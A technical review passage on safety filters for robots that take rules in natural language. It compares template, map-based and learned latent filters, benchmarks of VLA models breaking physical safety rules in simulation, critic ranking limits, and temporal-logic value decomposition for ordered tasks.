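*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets a person add rules while a wheeled robot is driving. The vision-language model OWLv2 takes the instructions and the current camera image and draws a box around whatever matches. The software uses depth readings to project this box onto the floor and adds the resulting area to the failure set. It then solves the reachability problem again for a three-dimensional state, the robot's position and heading. It starts from the old value function, which saves time because a new obstacle mainly changes the values near it.

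Santos and colleagues tested the filter in two simulated homes, where the robot had to stay out of a workout corner and off an expensive rug. An ordinary map treats a rug or exercise mat as free floor because its shape doesn't mark it as an obstacle. Only the robot with both the language input and the safety filter obeyed the rules. A planner that was given the forbidden areas but had no filter collided in one home and drove over the rug in the other. On a real LoCoBot, the filter kept the robot out of an area marked with caution tape. The trip took 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a robot that drove through the tape. The researchers report no failure rates over repeated runs, so the results show that the filter can work but not how reliably.

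In one test, the update took 3 seconds, long enough for a robot at the top speed of 1 m/s to travel 3 m. When the instruction came too late, the robot entered the forbidden area, and the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible.

Vague wording was a bigger problem. When the person said "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size, so some of it was missing. With "exercise station", it was four times too large and covered most of the room.

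### A template for each instruction

A patch on the floor can't express "move slowly near the sofa". Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, had GPT-4o turn each instruction into a template with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. For a rule such as "be extra careful near stairs", the margin is, slightly simplified,

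$$l = \max\{\, d - b,\; v_{\max} - v \,\},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the stairs, $b$ the buffer, $v$ the robot's speed and $v_{\max}$ the limit. The robot is safe if it is far enough away *or* slow enough. With a buffer of 1 m and a limit of 0.3 m/s, a robot that passes at 0.6 m and 0.5 m/s has a margin of −0.2. It can fix this by slowing to 0.2 m/s or by keeping more than 1 m away.

The system combines two image models to locate the object. The first can match almost any description to part of an image, but its outlines are blurry, so the system takes sharp outlines from a second model, which can't match them to the description. The system keeps the sharp regions that overlap enough with the blurry ones and uses depth readings to build a 3D map of the object.

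A predictive filter then enforces the rule. It samples 50 command sequences in each of two rounds, searching for the one with the largest minimum margin. If the predicted path under the task policy's command has too small a margin, the filter sends the first command of the safest sequence instead. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a safe command at the next step, since the filter predicts only a short way ahead and sampling can miss a safe sequence. But the simulated robot could brake from its top speed of 1.5 m/s in half a second, so a short prediction was usually enough.

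They ran each instruction five times in simulation. The table shows how often the robot obeyed the rule, compared with a filter that only prevented collisions:

| Type of rule | Example | Filter with language | Collision filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | Avoid the swimming pool | 100% | 25% |
| Spatial relationship | Don't go beneath the table | 100% | 80% |
| Minimum distance | Stay 0.25 m from cars | 100% | 0% |
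| Speed | Move slowly near the sofa | 93% | 17% |
| Two rules at once | Avoid the table, go slowly on the carpet | 93% | 33% |
| Vague intent | Be extra careful near stairs | 100% | 0% |

The simulated sensors were perfect, and the route planner also had access to the forbidden areas, so the filter alone doesn't explain how well the robot obeyed the rule. The robot could also obey the rule without reaching its goal. With vague rules, it reached the goal in only 60% of runs. In half of the remaining runs, the system had marked too large an area as forbidden, and in the other half, the filter kept overriding the planner until time ran out.

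GPT-4o translated the instruction into a correct template in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. The test covered only 12 instructions, each tried five times.

A real TurtleBot in a cluttered office was told "Don't go under the standing desk". The robot's laser scanner had not mapped the space under the desk as an obstacle, so a collision filter let the robot try the shortcut. With the language filter, the robot went around the desk. The larger boxes from the method of Santos and colleagues blocked so much of the office that the robot never reached its goal. A box that is too large at least keeps the robot out of the forbidden area, but if the image models miss the desk, the filter has no forbidden area to enforce.

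### One filter that takes the sentence as input

Templates can express only the kinds of rules that their designers planned for. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead trains a latent filter on the sentence itself. The vision-language part of π0.5 processes two camera images, the sentence and the robot's joint data together into 968 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. The filter averages these into one vector $z$. A critic network estimates the safety value $Q(z,a)$ of each action $a$, and an actor network serves as the fallback policy. Both learn from the discounted reachability equation. Because $z$ depends on the sentence, the same scene can have different safety values under different rules.

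If the task policy's action has too low a value, the filter tries random variations of it and, in one task, actions from the fallback policy as well. It picks the closest action that the critic rates as safe. If there is none, the fallback policy takes over.

The three tasks were all simulated, with simple hand-written controllers as task policies. In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal while avoiding one or two named objects among a milk box, a wine bottle and a book. In Safe Wipe, it wipes dirt off a table among the same objects. In Stack Blocks, the rule names the next block to pick up, but the controller always reaches for the nearest block, which at the start is never the right one. Tabbara and colleagues compared the general filter with specialized filters that had each learned a single rule, in 50 scenes per task:

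| Result, using camera images | No filter | Specialized filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: collided with a named object | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Safe Grab: placed the block | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Safe Wipe: collided with a named object | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Safe Wipe: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Three blocks: picked in the right order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Three blocks: finished the stack | 0% | 34% | 52% |

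The general filter did well with the blocks, probably because the rules differ only in the color they name. It was nearly useless in Safe Wipe, where the arm still collided in 72% of episodes and hardly cleaned anything. Better perception alone wouldn't prevent the collisions. When the filter received the exact positions of all objects, collisions fell to 48% in Safe Wipe but stayed at 46% in Safe Grab.

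A filter could also reduce collisions by avoiding every object, whatever it was told. To rule this out, Tabbara and colleagues put two objects in each scene, named one as forbidden and had the controller drive the arm toward each in turn. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of trials and the permitted one in 74%. In Safe Wipe, the figures were 38% and 56%. The researchers don't report rates without the filter for this test, and the 76% and 84% in the table come from different scenes, so comparing 76% with 26% doesn't fairly measure the filter's effect.

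With objects that the filter had never seen in training, the difference nearly disappeared in Safe Grab, where the arm touched the forbidden object in 52% of trials and the permitted one in 60%. In Safe Wipe, both figures rose, to 56% and 70%, so the filter was intervening less. New block colors caused no trouble with three blocks, where the order was right in 82% of episodes, but with four blocks the figure fell from 64% to 44%. The filter has therefore learned to connect some new words with new objects, but not reliably enough to protect an unfamiliar object such as a wineglass.

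The filter is also too slow to run in real time. It takes about 220 milliseconds to choose the closest safe action, but the robot needs a command every 50 milliseconds, so the simulator had to wait. Using the fallback policy directly took 43 milliseconds and gave similar collision rates, but the arm finished the three-block stack in only 33% of episodes, compared with 52% when the filter chose the closest safe action.

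### Vision-language models as judges of failure

Training the critic requires knowing which states count as failures. Tabbara and colleagues used distances from the simulator, with a limit of 2 cm for the named objects. Distances don't work for a rule like "don't make a mess", so they tested whether vision-language models could judge failures from images. They gave eleven models 500 images each, with a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". In half the images, the robot was touching the object or had knocked it over.

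| Model | Recognized violations | Recognized harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% | 95% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 86% | 36% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% |

Gemini had the best overall accuracy, 76%, but missed more than 40% of violations. Five of the eleven models labeled nearly every scene harmless. Showing Gemini ten consecutive frames instead of one didn't help. It recognized only 38% of the short clips that contained a violation. Part of the problem is basic perception, since Gemini identified the object in the gripper in only 74% of images and no other model did so in much more than half. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on labels like these would learn to treat many collisions as safe.

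### Telling the robot instead of the filter

Putting the rule in the robot's own instruction would be simpler than adding a filter, but Tabbara and colleagues give two examples in which this failed with π0.5. When the robot was told not to hit or grasp any object, it tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. When it was told to open a drawer without touching anything else, it put the bowl on top of the drawer.

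*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically how well such models handle danger without a filter. The benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. Four groups are physical, and any violation, such as touching a forbidden object or pressing too hard on a person's hand, ends the episode as a failure. To create training data, people set a few key poses per task and a motion planner filled in the paths. This gave 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, all at the two easier levels.

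Of the eight VLA models that Cui and colleagues trained on this data, π0.5 did best overall. Its rates of success without a violation were:

| Group | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects by a safe part | 79% | 59% | 35% |
| Working with a simulated person | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a table | 58% | 63% | 57% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55% | 59% | 51% |

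The demonstrations made a large difference. π0.5 collided in 76% of episodes without any training on the benchmark, and in 60% after training on obstacle-free demonstrations. After the full training, it collided in 10% of episodes at the hardest level of the last group, and most of its failures there involved no collision. In general, the models often hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in awkward positions or picked up the wrong object.

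The fifth group tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. No robot moves in this part, and Cui and colleagues replaced the eight VLA models with two models built to reason about robot tasks. RoboBrain2.0-7B refused 80% of openly harmful instructions, 40% of those that hid a physical danger and 20% of those where the danger depended on the surroundings. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. A system that relies on either model to notice unstated dangers would therefore miss most of those that depend on the surroundings.

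### How near is "near"?

"Stay away from the chairs" doesn't specify a distance, so GPT-4o has to choose one for the template. Suppose a robot with a radius of 0.25 m has to pass between a chair and a wall that are 1.2 m apart. A 0.5 m buffer around the chair leaves 0.2 m to spare, but a 0.8 m buffer closes the passage and the robot never reaches its goal. By contrast, the general filter of Tabbara and colleagues learned a fixed limit of 2 cm, so a user who wants the arm to stay *well* away from the wine bottle cannot increase it.

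People also leave out rules that seem obvious to them. Someone who asks a robot to keep the cup away from the laptop probably also wants it kept away from the phone, and may not mind an empty cup being near either. Brunke and colleagues have the language model fill in such rules, but this protects the phone only if the model includes it and the cameras have detected it. The system of Feng and colleagues can even turn a remark into a rule. One of their instructions was just "Fruits can fall from the trees".

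Sometimes the words don't fit the scene. Tabbara and colleagues asked for a "cube" of a certain color when only cylinders were present. The arm still picked the blocks in the right order in 64% of episodes, apparently going by color. That is a sensible guess when stacking blocks, but if the rule protects something valuable, the robot should stop and ask, as GPT-4o did with unclear instructions.

### What a person can check before the robot moves

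With Santos and colleagues' method, the user can look at a map of the forbidden area and would quickly see that "exercise station" has blocked most of the room. Feng and colleagues' system produces the completed template, so the user can correct a buffer of 0.8 m to 0.5 m. Brunke and colleagues' system produces a readable list of pairs, in which a missing phone would be easy to notice. The user needs to check both the rule and the map, because a correct template for "desk" doesn't help if the cameras have marked the wrong piece of furniture. Feng and colleagues show a user clarifying an instruction, but they don't test how often users notice a mistake.

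The general filter offers nothing comparable, because the boundary between safe and unsafe is spread over the weights of a neural network. Before the robot moves, a user can only read back the sentence and perhaps have the critic score some example actions. For an important rule, translation is the better choice today, even though it covers fewer kinds of rules.

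## Multi-step household tasks in simulation: what changes when the task is long

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to existing benchmarks without changing the tasks or retraining the models. On LIBERO-10, LIBERO's suite of simulated multi-step tasks, the VLA model π0.5 completed the task in 88.5% of episodes. It broke a safety rule in nearly a third of those successes, or 28.5% of all episodes.

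An episode counts as unsafe if a contact force exceeds 200 N, an object unrelated to the task moves more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees. The rules also limit joint torque and slipping grasps, and forbid the arm from hitting itself. Each rule applies only where it makes sense. For example, the tilt limit doesn't apply when the robot puts a bottle into a wine rack, because the bottle has to tilt to go in.

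The safety rate is the share of all episodes without a violation, including those in which the robot failed. The success-but-unsafe rate is the share in which the robot completed the task and broke a rule. For π0.5, with 200 episodes per suite, the results were:

| Suite | Success | Safe | Success but unsafe | Most common violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 75.5% | 23.5% | moved another object (23.5%) |
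| Object | 100% | 98.0% | 2.0% | force, moved another object (1.0% each) |
| Goal | 99.0% | 67.5% | 31.5% | force (23.5%) |
| LIBERO-10 | 88.5% | 69.5% | 28.5% | force (22.5%) |

Task length may not explain the last row, since the Goal tasks are short and did slightly worse. The pattern isn't limited to π0.5. Averaged over all 18 models tested, 68% of episodes were safe on both Goal and LIBERO-10, compared with 85% on Spatial and 92% on Object.

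The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length. On one Goal task, even the model with the best record broke a rule in 89.5% of its successes. In a suite of ten tasks, one task like this adds about nine percentage points to the unsafe rate. The suites also differ in their rules, because the tilt limit applies only on LIBERO-10. Isolating the effect of length would require testing the same steps separately and in sequence.

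A fourth measure, the Violation Severity Index, measures how far the worst violation in each episode went past the safety limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. For force, 200 N scores 0 and 400 N or more scores 1. π0.5 averaged 0.147 with safe episodes counted as 0, or about 0.66 per unsafe episode. For force, a score of 0.66 would mean a peak of about 330 N.

The force figures need some caution because the simulator calculates brief impacts imprecisely, and the typical force violation on LIBERO lasted a single control step of 0.05 seconds. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for at least two steps, 64% of the force violations disappeared. By that count, the 15 models with success rates above 90% were still unsafe in 10 to 22% of episodes, down from 18 to 28%. On kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, another simulator, 38% to 56% of successes broke a rule under the original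 count, depending on the model.

### How small risks add up

Length does matter when every decision carries some risk. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure. In a ten-minute task it makes 6,000 decisions. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{6000} \approx 45\%.$$

To bring this down to 1%, the risk per decision would have to be about 1 in 600,000.

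Real errors are rarely independent. If they all come from one badly lit corner, they will cluster in the tasks that take the robot there, and fewer tasks will fail. Without assuming independence, we can say only that the risk for the whole task is at least 0.01% and at most 60%, the sum of the individual risks.

Risk does not accumulate this way inside a true safe set, because the filter always has a safe command there. The risk per decision is zero, so the total risk over 6,000 decisions is also zero. The induction proof from the first section applies to any number of steps, as long as its assumptions hold.

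An estimated safe set wrongly includes some unsafe states. The longer the task, the more chances the robot has to enter one of them, where the proof no longer holds. A long task can also take the robot further from its training data, for example when it has to start the second step with a bowl it tipped over during the first.

### A filter that can see the future

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, used the simulator itself as the filter's world model to find out how much a filter could achieve if its predictions were perfect. A program can save the simulator's exact state, try a motion, check the result and then restore the state.

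Each of π0.5's plans contains ten actions covering half a second, and the robot carries out five of them before the model plans again. The model generates 16 candidate motions, each from a different set of random numbers. The filter simulates the first one, and if it breaks no rule, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the filter simulates the other 15 and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short fallback motions. One lifts the hand by about 2 cm, and the other lifts it while moving it away from the nearest object outside the task. The rules are a subset of those in SafeVLA-Bench, with a looser tilt limit of 30 degrees on LIBERO-10.

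On LIBERO-10, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%. Bolla paired each of the 200 filtered episodes with an unfiltered one that had the same layout and random numbers. The filter made 50 unsafe episodes safe and three safe ones unsafe. Task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%, a smaller loss than *VLSA* reported for AEGIS on its Long suite. Even so, the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

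Even with perfect prediction, 6% of episodes were unsafe. The filter checks only half a second ahead and has no backup set, so it can approve a motion that leads to a state with no safe continuation. Its performance also depends on the actions the policy proposes. With another VLA model, π0-FAST, the same filter raised safety on LIBERO-10 from 40.4% to only 63.4%.

### Recognizing danger versus choosing an action

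A real robot can't save the state of the world and return to it, so it would need a learned model in place of the simulator. Bolla trained six networks, called critics, to estimate the probability that a motion will break a rule. They were trained on simulated outcomes from 46,202 decisions, each with 16 candidate motions.

The usual score for such a critic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect critic scores 1. When Bolla pooled the cases from all decisions, the critics scored between 0.778 and 0.864, which looks good enough for a filter.

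But a filter has to choose between motions that all start from the same state. Suppose it makes two decisions, each with 16 candidate motions. In the first, the hand is in open space, all the candidates are safe, and the critic gives each a danger score of 0.05. In the second, the hand is next to a bottle, half of the candidates would knock it over, and the critic gives all 16 a score of 0.6. The pooled AUROC is 0.83, because the eight unsafe motions score higher than the 16 in open space and tie with the eight safe ones near the bottle. However, the critic's scores can't help the filter choose a safe motion near the bottle, because they are the same for all 16 candidates.

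Bolla therefore also computed the AUROC separately within each decision that had both safe and unsafe candidates, and averaged the results. The five critics that took the candidate motion as input scored only 0.551 to 0.560 on this measure, including one that also received the exact positions of all objects. The sixth critic received only the state, so it could not rank the candidates within a decision, yet its pooled AUROC of 0.864 was as high as any other critic's.

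The critics were slightly better than chance. When the policy's first motion was unsafe and a safe alternative existed, the best critic found a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick. Models that predict the future explicitly did no better at ranking. A learned dynamics model scored 0.571 and a latent world model about 0.46. For objects that the robot disturbed, the positions predicted by Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts video images, were off by a median of 6.5 mm, whereas assuming that nothing would move gave an error of 5.8 mm.

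The training data may be part of the problem. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions, or 3.6%, had both safe and unsafe candidates, and all came from one policy. Learned critics might therefore still be able to rank actions, but Bolla's result shows that a high score for recognizing unsafe states is poor evidence that they can. This matters for LatentCBF and for the language-conditioned filter of Tabbara and colleagues, since both use a learned value to pick a safe action close to the task policy's.

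### Errors of a few millimeters

Bolla also gave the exact simulator slightly wrong object positions. An error of a millimeter or two can change whether a passing finger touches a cup. In saved decisions from the Spatial suite, the filter still recognized unsafe motions almost as well with a median error of 2.35 mm (AUROC 0.95). But the share of cases in which it picked a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% for picking at random.

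A median error of 3.18 mm while the filter was running removed 70% of its safety gain on Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10, though the 34% figure is statistically uncertain. Part of this loss comes from the 5 mm rule. If the error makes an object appear to have already moved more than 5 mm, the filter treats the rule as broken and can't warn of a new violation.

A low median position error isn't enough, either. Bolla tested a network that reads positions from camera images. Its median error was 0.56 mm for objects outside the task, but one reading in ten was off by at least 3.4 mm, and the errors were larger for objects the robot had to handle. The filter kept 6.5 percentage points less of its safety gain with this network than with artificial errors of a similar median. Errors in physics can also do more damage than errors in position. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction hurt the choice of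 motions more than a position error of 9.42 mm.

### When every option is bad

In 44% of the LIBERO-10 decisions where the first motion was unsafe, none of 64 candidates from π0.5 was safe. Ranking candidates can't help in those cases, so the filter needs its fallback motions. Without them, safety on LIBERO-10 fell by 9.5 percentage points.

The opposite test weakens Bolla's emphasis on ranking. When the first motion was unsafe, a simpler filter skipped the other 15 candidates and used only the two fallback motions. Its safety rate was within 3.5 points of the full filter's, although task success fell by 7 points instead of 5. For π0.5, then, most of the gain came from knowing exactly whether the planned motion or a small lift of the hand would be safer. That still requires comparing actions from one state, but it is much easier than ranking 16 similar motions.

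The filter is also far too slow for a robot. On Bolla's computer, it took 5 to 8 seconds on average when the first motion was unsafe, while the robot needs a decision every 0.25 seconds. All the results come from simulation.

### Rules about order and history

Long tasks also bring a different kind of rule, such as "turn off the stove before leaving". A failure set that contains only positions can't express this rule, because standing outside the door is fine if the stove is off. For this rule, it is enough to add the stove's setting to the state and forbid being outside while the stove is on.

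Other rules depend on past events that the current scene doesn't show. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) includes a hygiene rule that a robot must not touch clean items after contact with raw food until it has been sanitized. The robot may therefore need to act differently on two identical camera images, depending on what its gripper touched five minutes earlier. *SENTINEL* (2025) includes a rule that a dangerous appliance must eventually be turned off after use. Without a deadline, there is no point at which a robot that keeps putting this off has broken the rule.

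Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its main operators are "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). The stove rule becomes

$$\text{inside} \;\, \mathsf{U} \;\, \text{off},$$

meaning that the robot stays inside until the stove is off, and that the stove does get turned off. To score a run, let $q$ be the robot's distance from the doorway in meters, positive inside and negative outside, and let $r$ be 1 when the stove is off and −1 when it is on. The score is

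$$\rho = \max_t \, \min\Big\{\, r(x_t),\; \min_{s<t} q(x_s) \Big\}.$$

If the robot comes within 0.5 m of the doorway, turns back, switches off the stove and then leaves, the score is 0.5. If it steps 0.2 m outside before switching off the stove, the score is −0.2. As before, a positive score means the robot obeyed the rule.

A value function gives the best score the robot can achieve from a given state. For an "always" rule, it is the safety value function, and for an "until" rule, it is the reach-avoid value that the running Go1 used. More complicated rules combine several such values.

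Software can use an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few conditions, to check a rule during a run. For the stove, these conditions could be "still on", "off in time" and "violated". *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the automaton's current condition to the robot's state, so whether a step breaks the rule no longer depends on what happened earlier.

They used such monitors on 200 simulated household tasks and found that 6 to 21% of successful episodes broke a rule, depending on the model. Models without training on these tasks seemed to be 78 to 83% safe, but mainly because they often touched nothing. When they touched an object involved in the task, they broke a rule in 30 to 54% of episodes. Training π0.5 on demonstrations that obeyed the rules raised the share of episodes in which it touched such an object from 41% to 84%, and lowered its violation rate in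 those episodes from 54% to 21%. The monitors only detect violations and do not stop the robot.

### Splitting a rule into simpler values

To enforce a rule, a filter must check whether the robot can still obey the whole rule, not just each part separately. Suppose a robot must reach both a stove and an exit, which are 6 m away in opposite directions, and has enough charge to drive 10 m. It can reach either one but not both, so the value for each part is positive even though the task is impossible.

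Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, prove that many temporal rules split into a graph of simpler value functions if each one takes account of what comes next. For "turn off the stove, then leave", the first step is to compute $V_{\text{leave}}$, which is positive wherever the robot can still get out safely. The target for the stove step is then

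$$\tilde r = \min\{\, r,\; V_{\text{leave}} \,\}.$$

The quantity $\tilde r$ is positive only if the stove is off and the robot still has enough charge to leave. The robot tracks its place in the graph as it runs. It follows the policy for the stove until $\tilde r$ is positive, then switches to the policy for leaving.

If the order is fixed, the graph is a chain that grows by one value per step. In a simple simulation, the method reliably handled chains of up to 128 targets. If the robot may visit $N$ targets in any order, it needs $2^N - 1$ values, one for every combination of targets that could remain, so two targets need 3 values and ten need 1,023. Sharpless and colleagues train one pair of small networks to represent all the values and policies in a graph. In simulation, their method had the highest success rate on three harder tasks, including one where an arm handled a cube and a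 drawer. They also ran it on a real drone that worked with a four-legged robot to herd three other drones through a gap.

Rules with an "or" are easy to misjudge when there are disturbances. Hirsch and colleagues describe a drone flying over water in strong gusts, where it must either reach a landing pad or stay within radio range for ten seconds. From some positions it can't guarantee either goal individually, but it can always achieve one of them by reacting to the wind. Taking the larger of the two separate values would therefore wrongly classify these positions as hopeless.

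### A robot that always has time left

A robot can also choose an action with the best value at every step and still never turn off the stove. If it can reach the stove now and could still do so a second later, waiting does not lower the value, so it may wait forever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) prevents this by having the robot choose actions that reach the best score in the fewest steps.

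They also turn the value function into a safety filter. The filter lets the task policy act as long as the robot could still obey the whole rule afterward. Otherwise, it takes the best action for obeying the rule. This ensures only that the robot can always still turn off the stove. The rule needs a deadline, such as "within 60 steps", for the filter to guarantee that the robot does turn it off.

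So and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated robots moving on a grid. The robots had to fetch a key before going through doors, put on gear before entering a worksite and stay exactly two squares apart. A filter that enforced only the distance and the walls kept them safe but left them deadlocked, like the robot that a barrier function held at the top of a round obstacle. With the filter for the full rule, they completed the task even when one robot's own policy was only for getting coffee. In a demonstration with a real drone, the run obeyed the whole rule only with the full filter. The drone also chose its moves on a grid, so these tests differ greatly from an arm working in a kitchen.

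### A formal rule and a record of progress

The proofs assume exact values and no randomness in how the robot moves. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions (2026)* warns that a robot may switch between policies at the wrong moment if the values are inaccurate, as they often are in reinforcement learning. The robot might treat the stove step as complete when it no longer has enough charge to leave.

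Someone also has to write the rule in temporal logic. The language templates described earlier have fields for distances and speeds but none for the order of actions. *STeP (2026)* derives temporal rules from instructions. It uses the spatial requirements directly in motion planning and monitors the temporal ones as the robot works. A missing "before" would be hard to notice on a map of forbidden areas, so the user would have to check the rule itself.

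The robot needs a correct record of what it has already done. In simulation, the monitors read this from the simulator, but a robot in a home has to infer it from its sensors. If it mistakes a burner on low heat for one that is off, it will mark the stove step as complete and head for the door. The next camera image can correct a wrong position estimate, but an error in the record can last for the rest of the task. The robot could check the stove again before leaving, but it can't tell by looking again whether its gripper touched raw chicken earlier.
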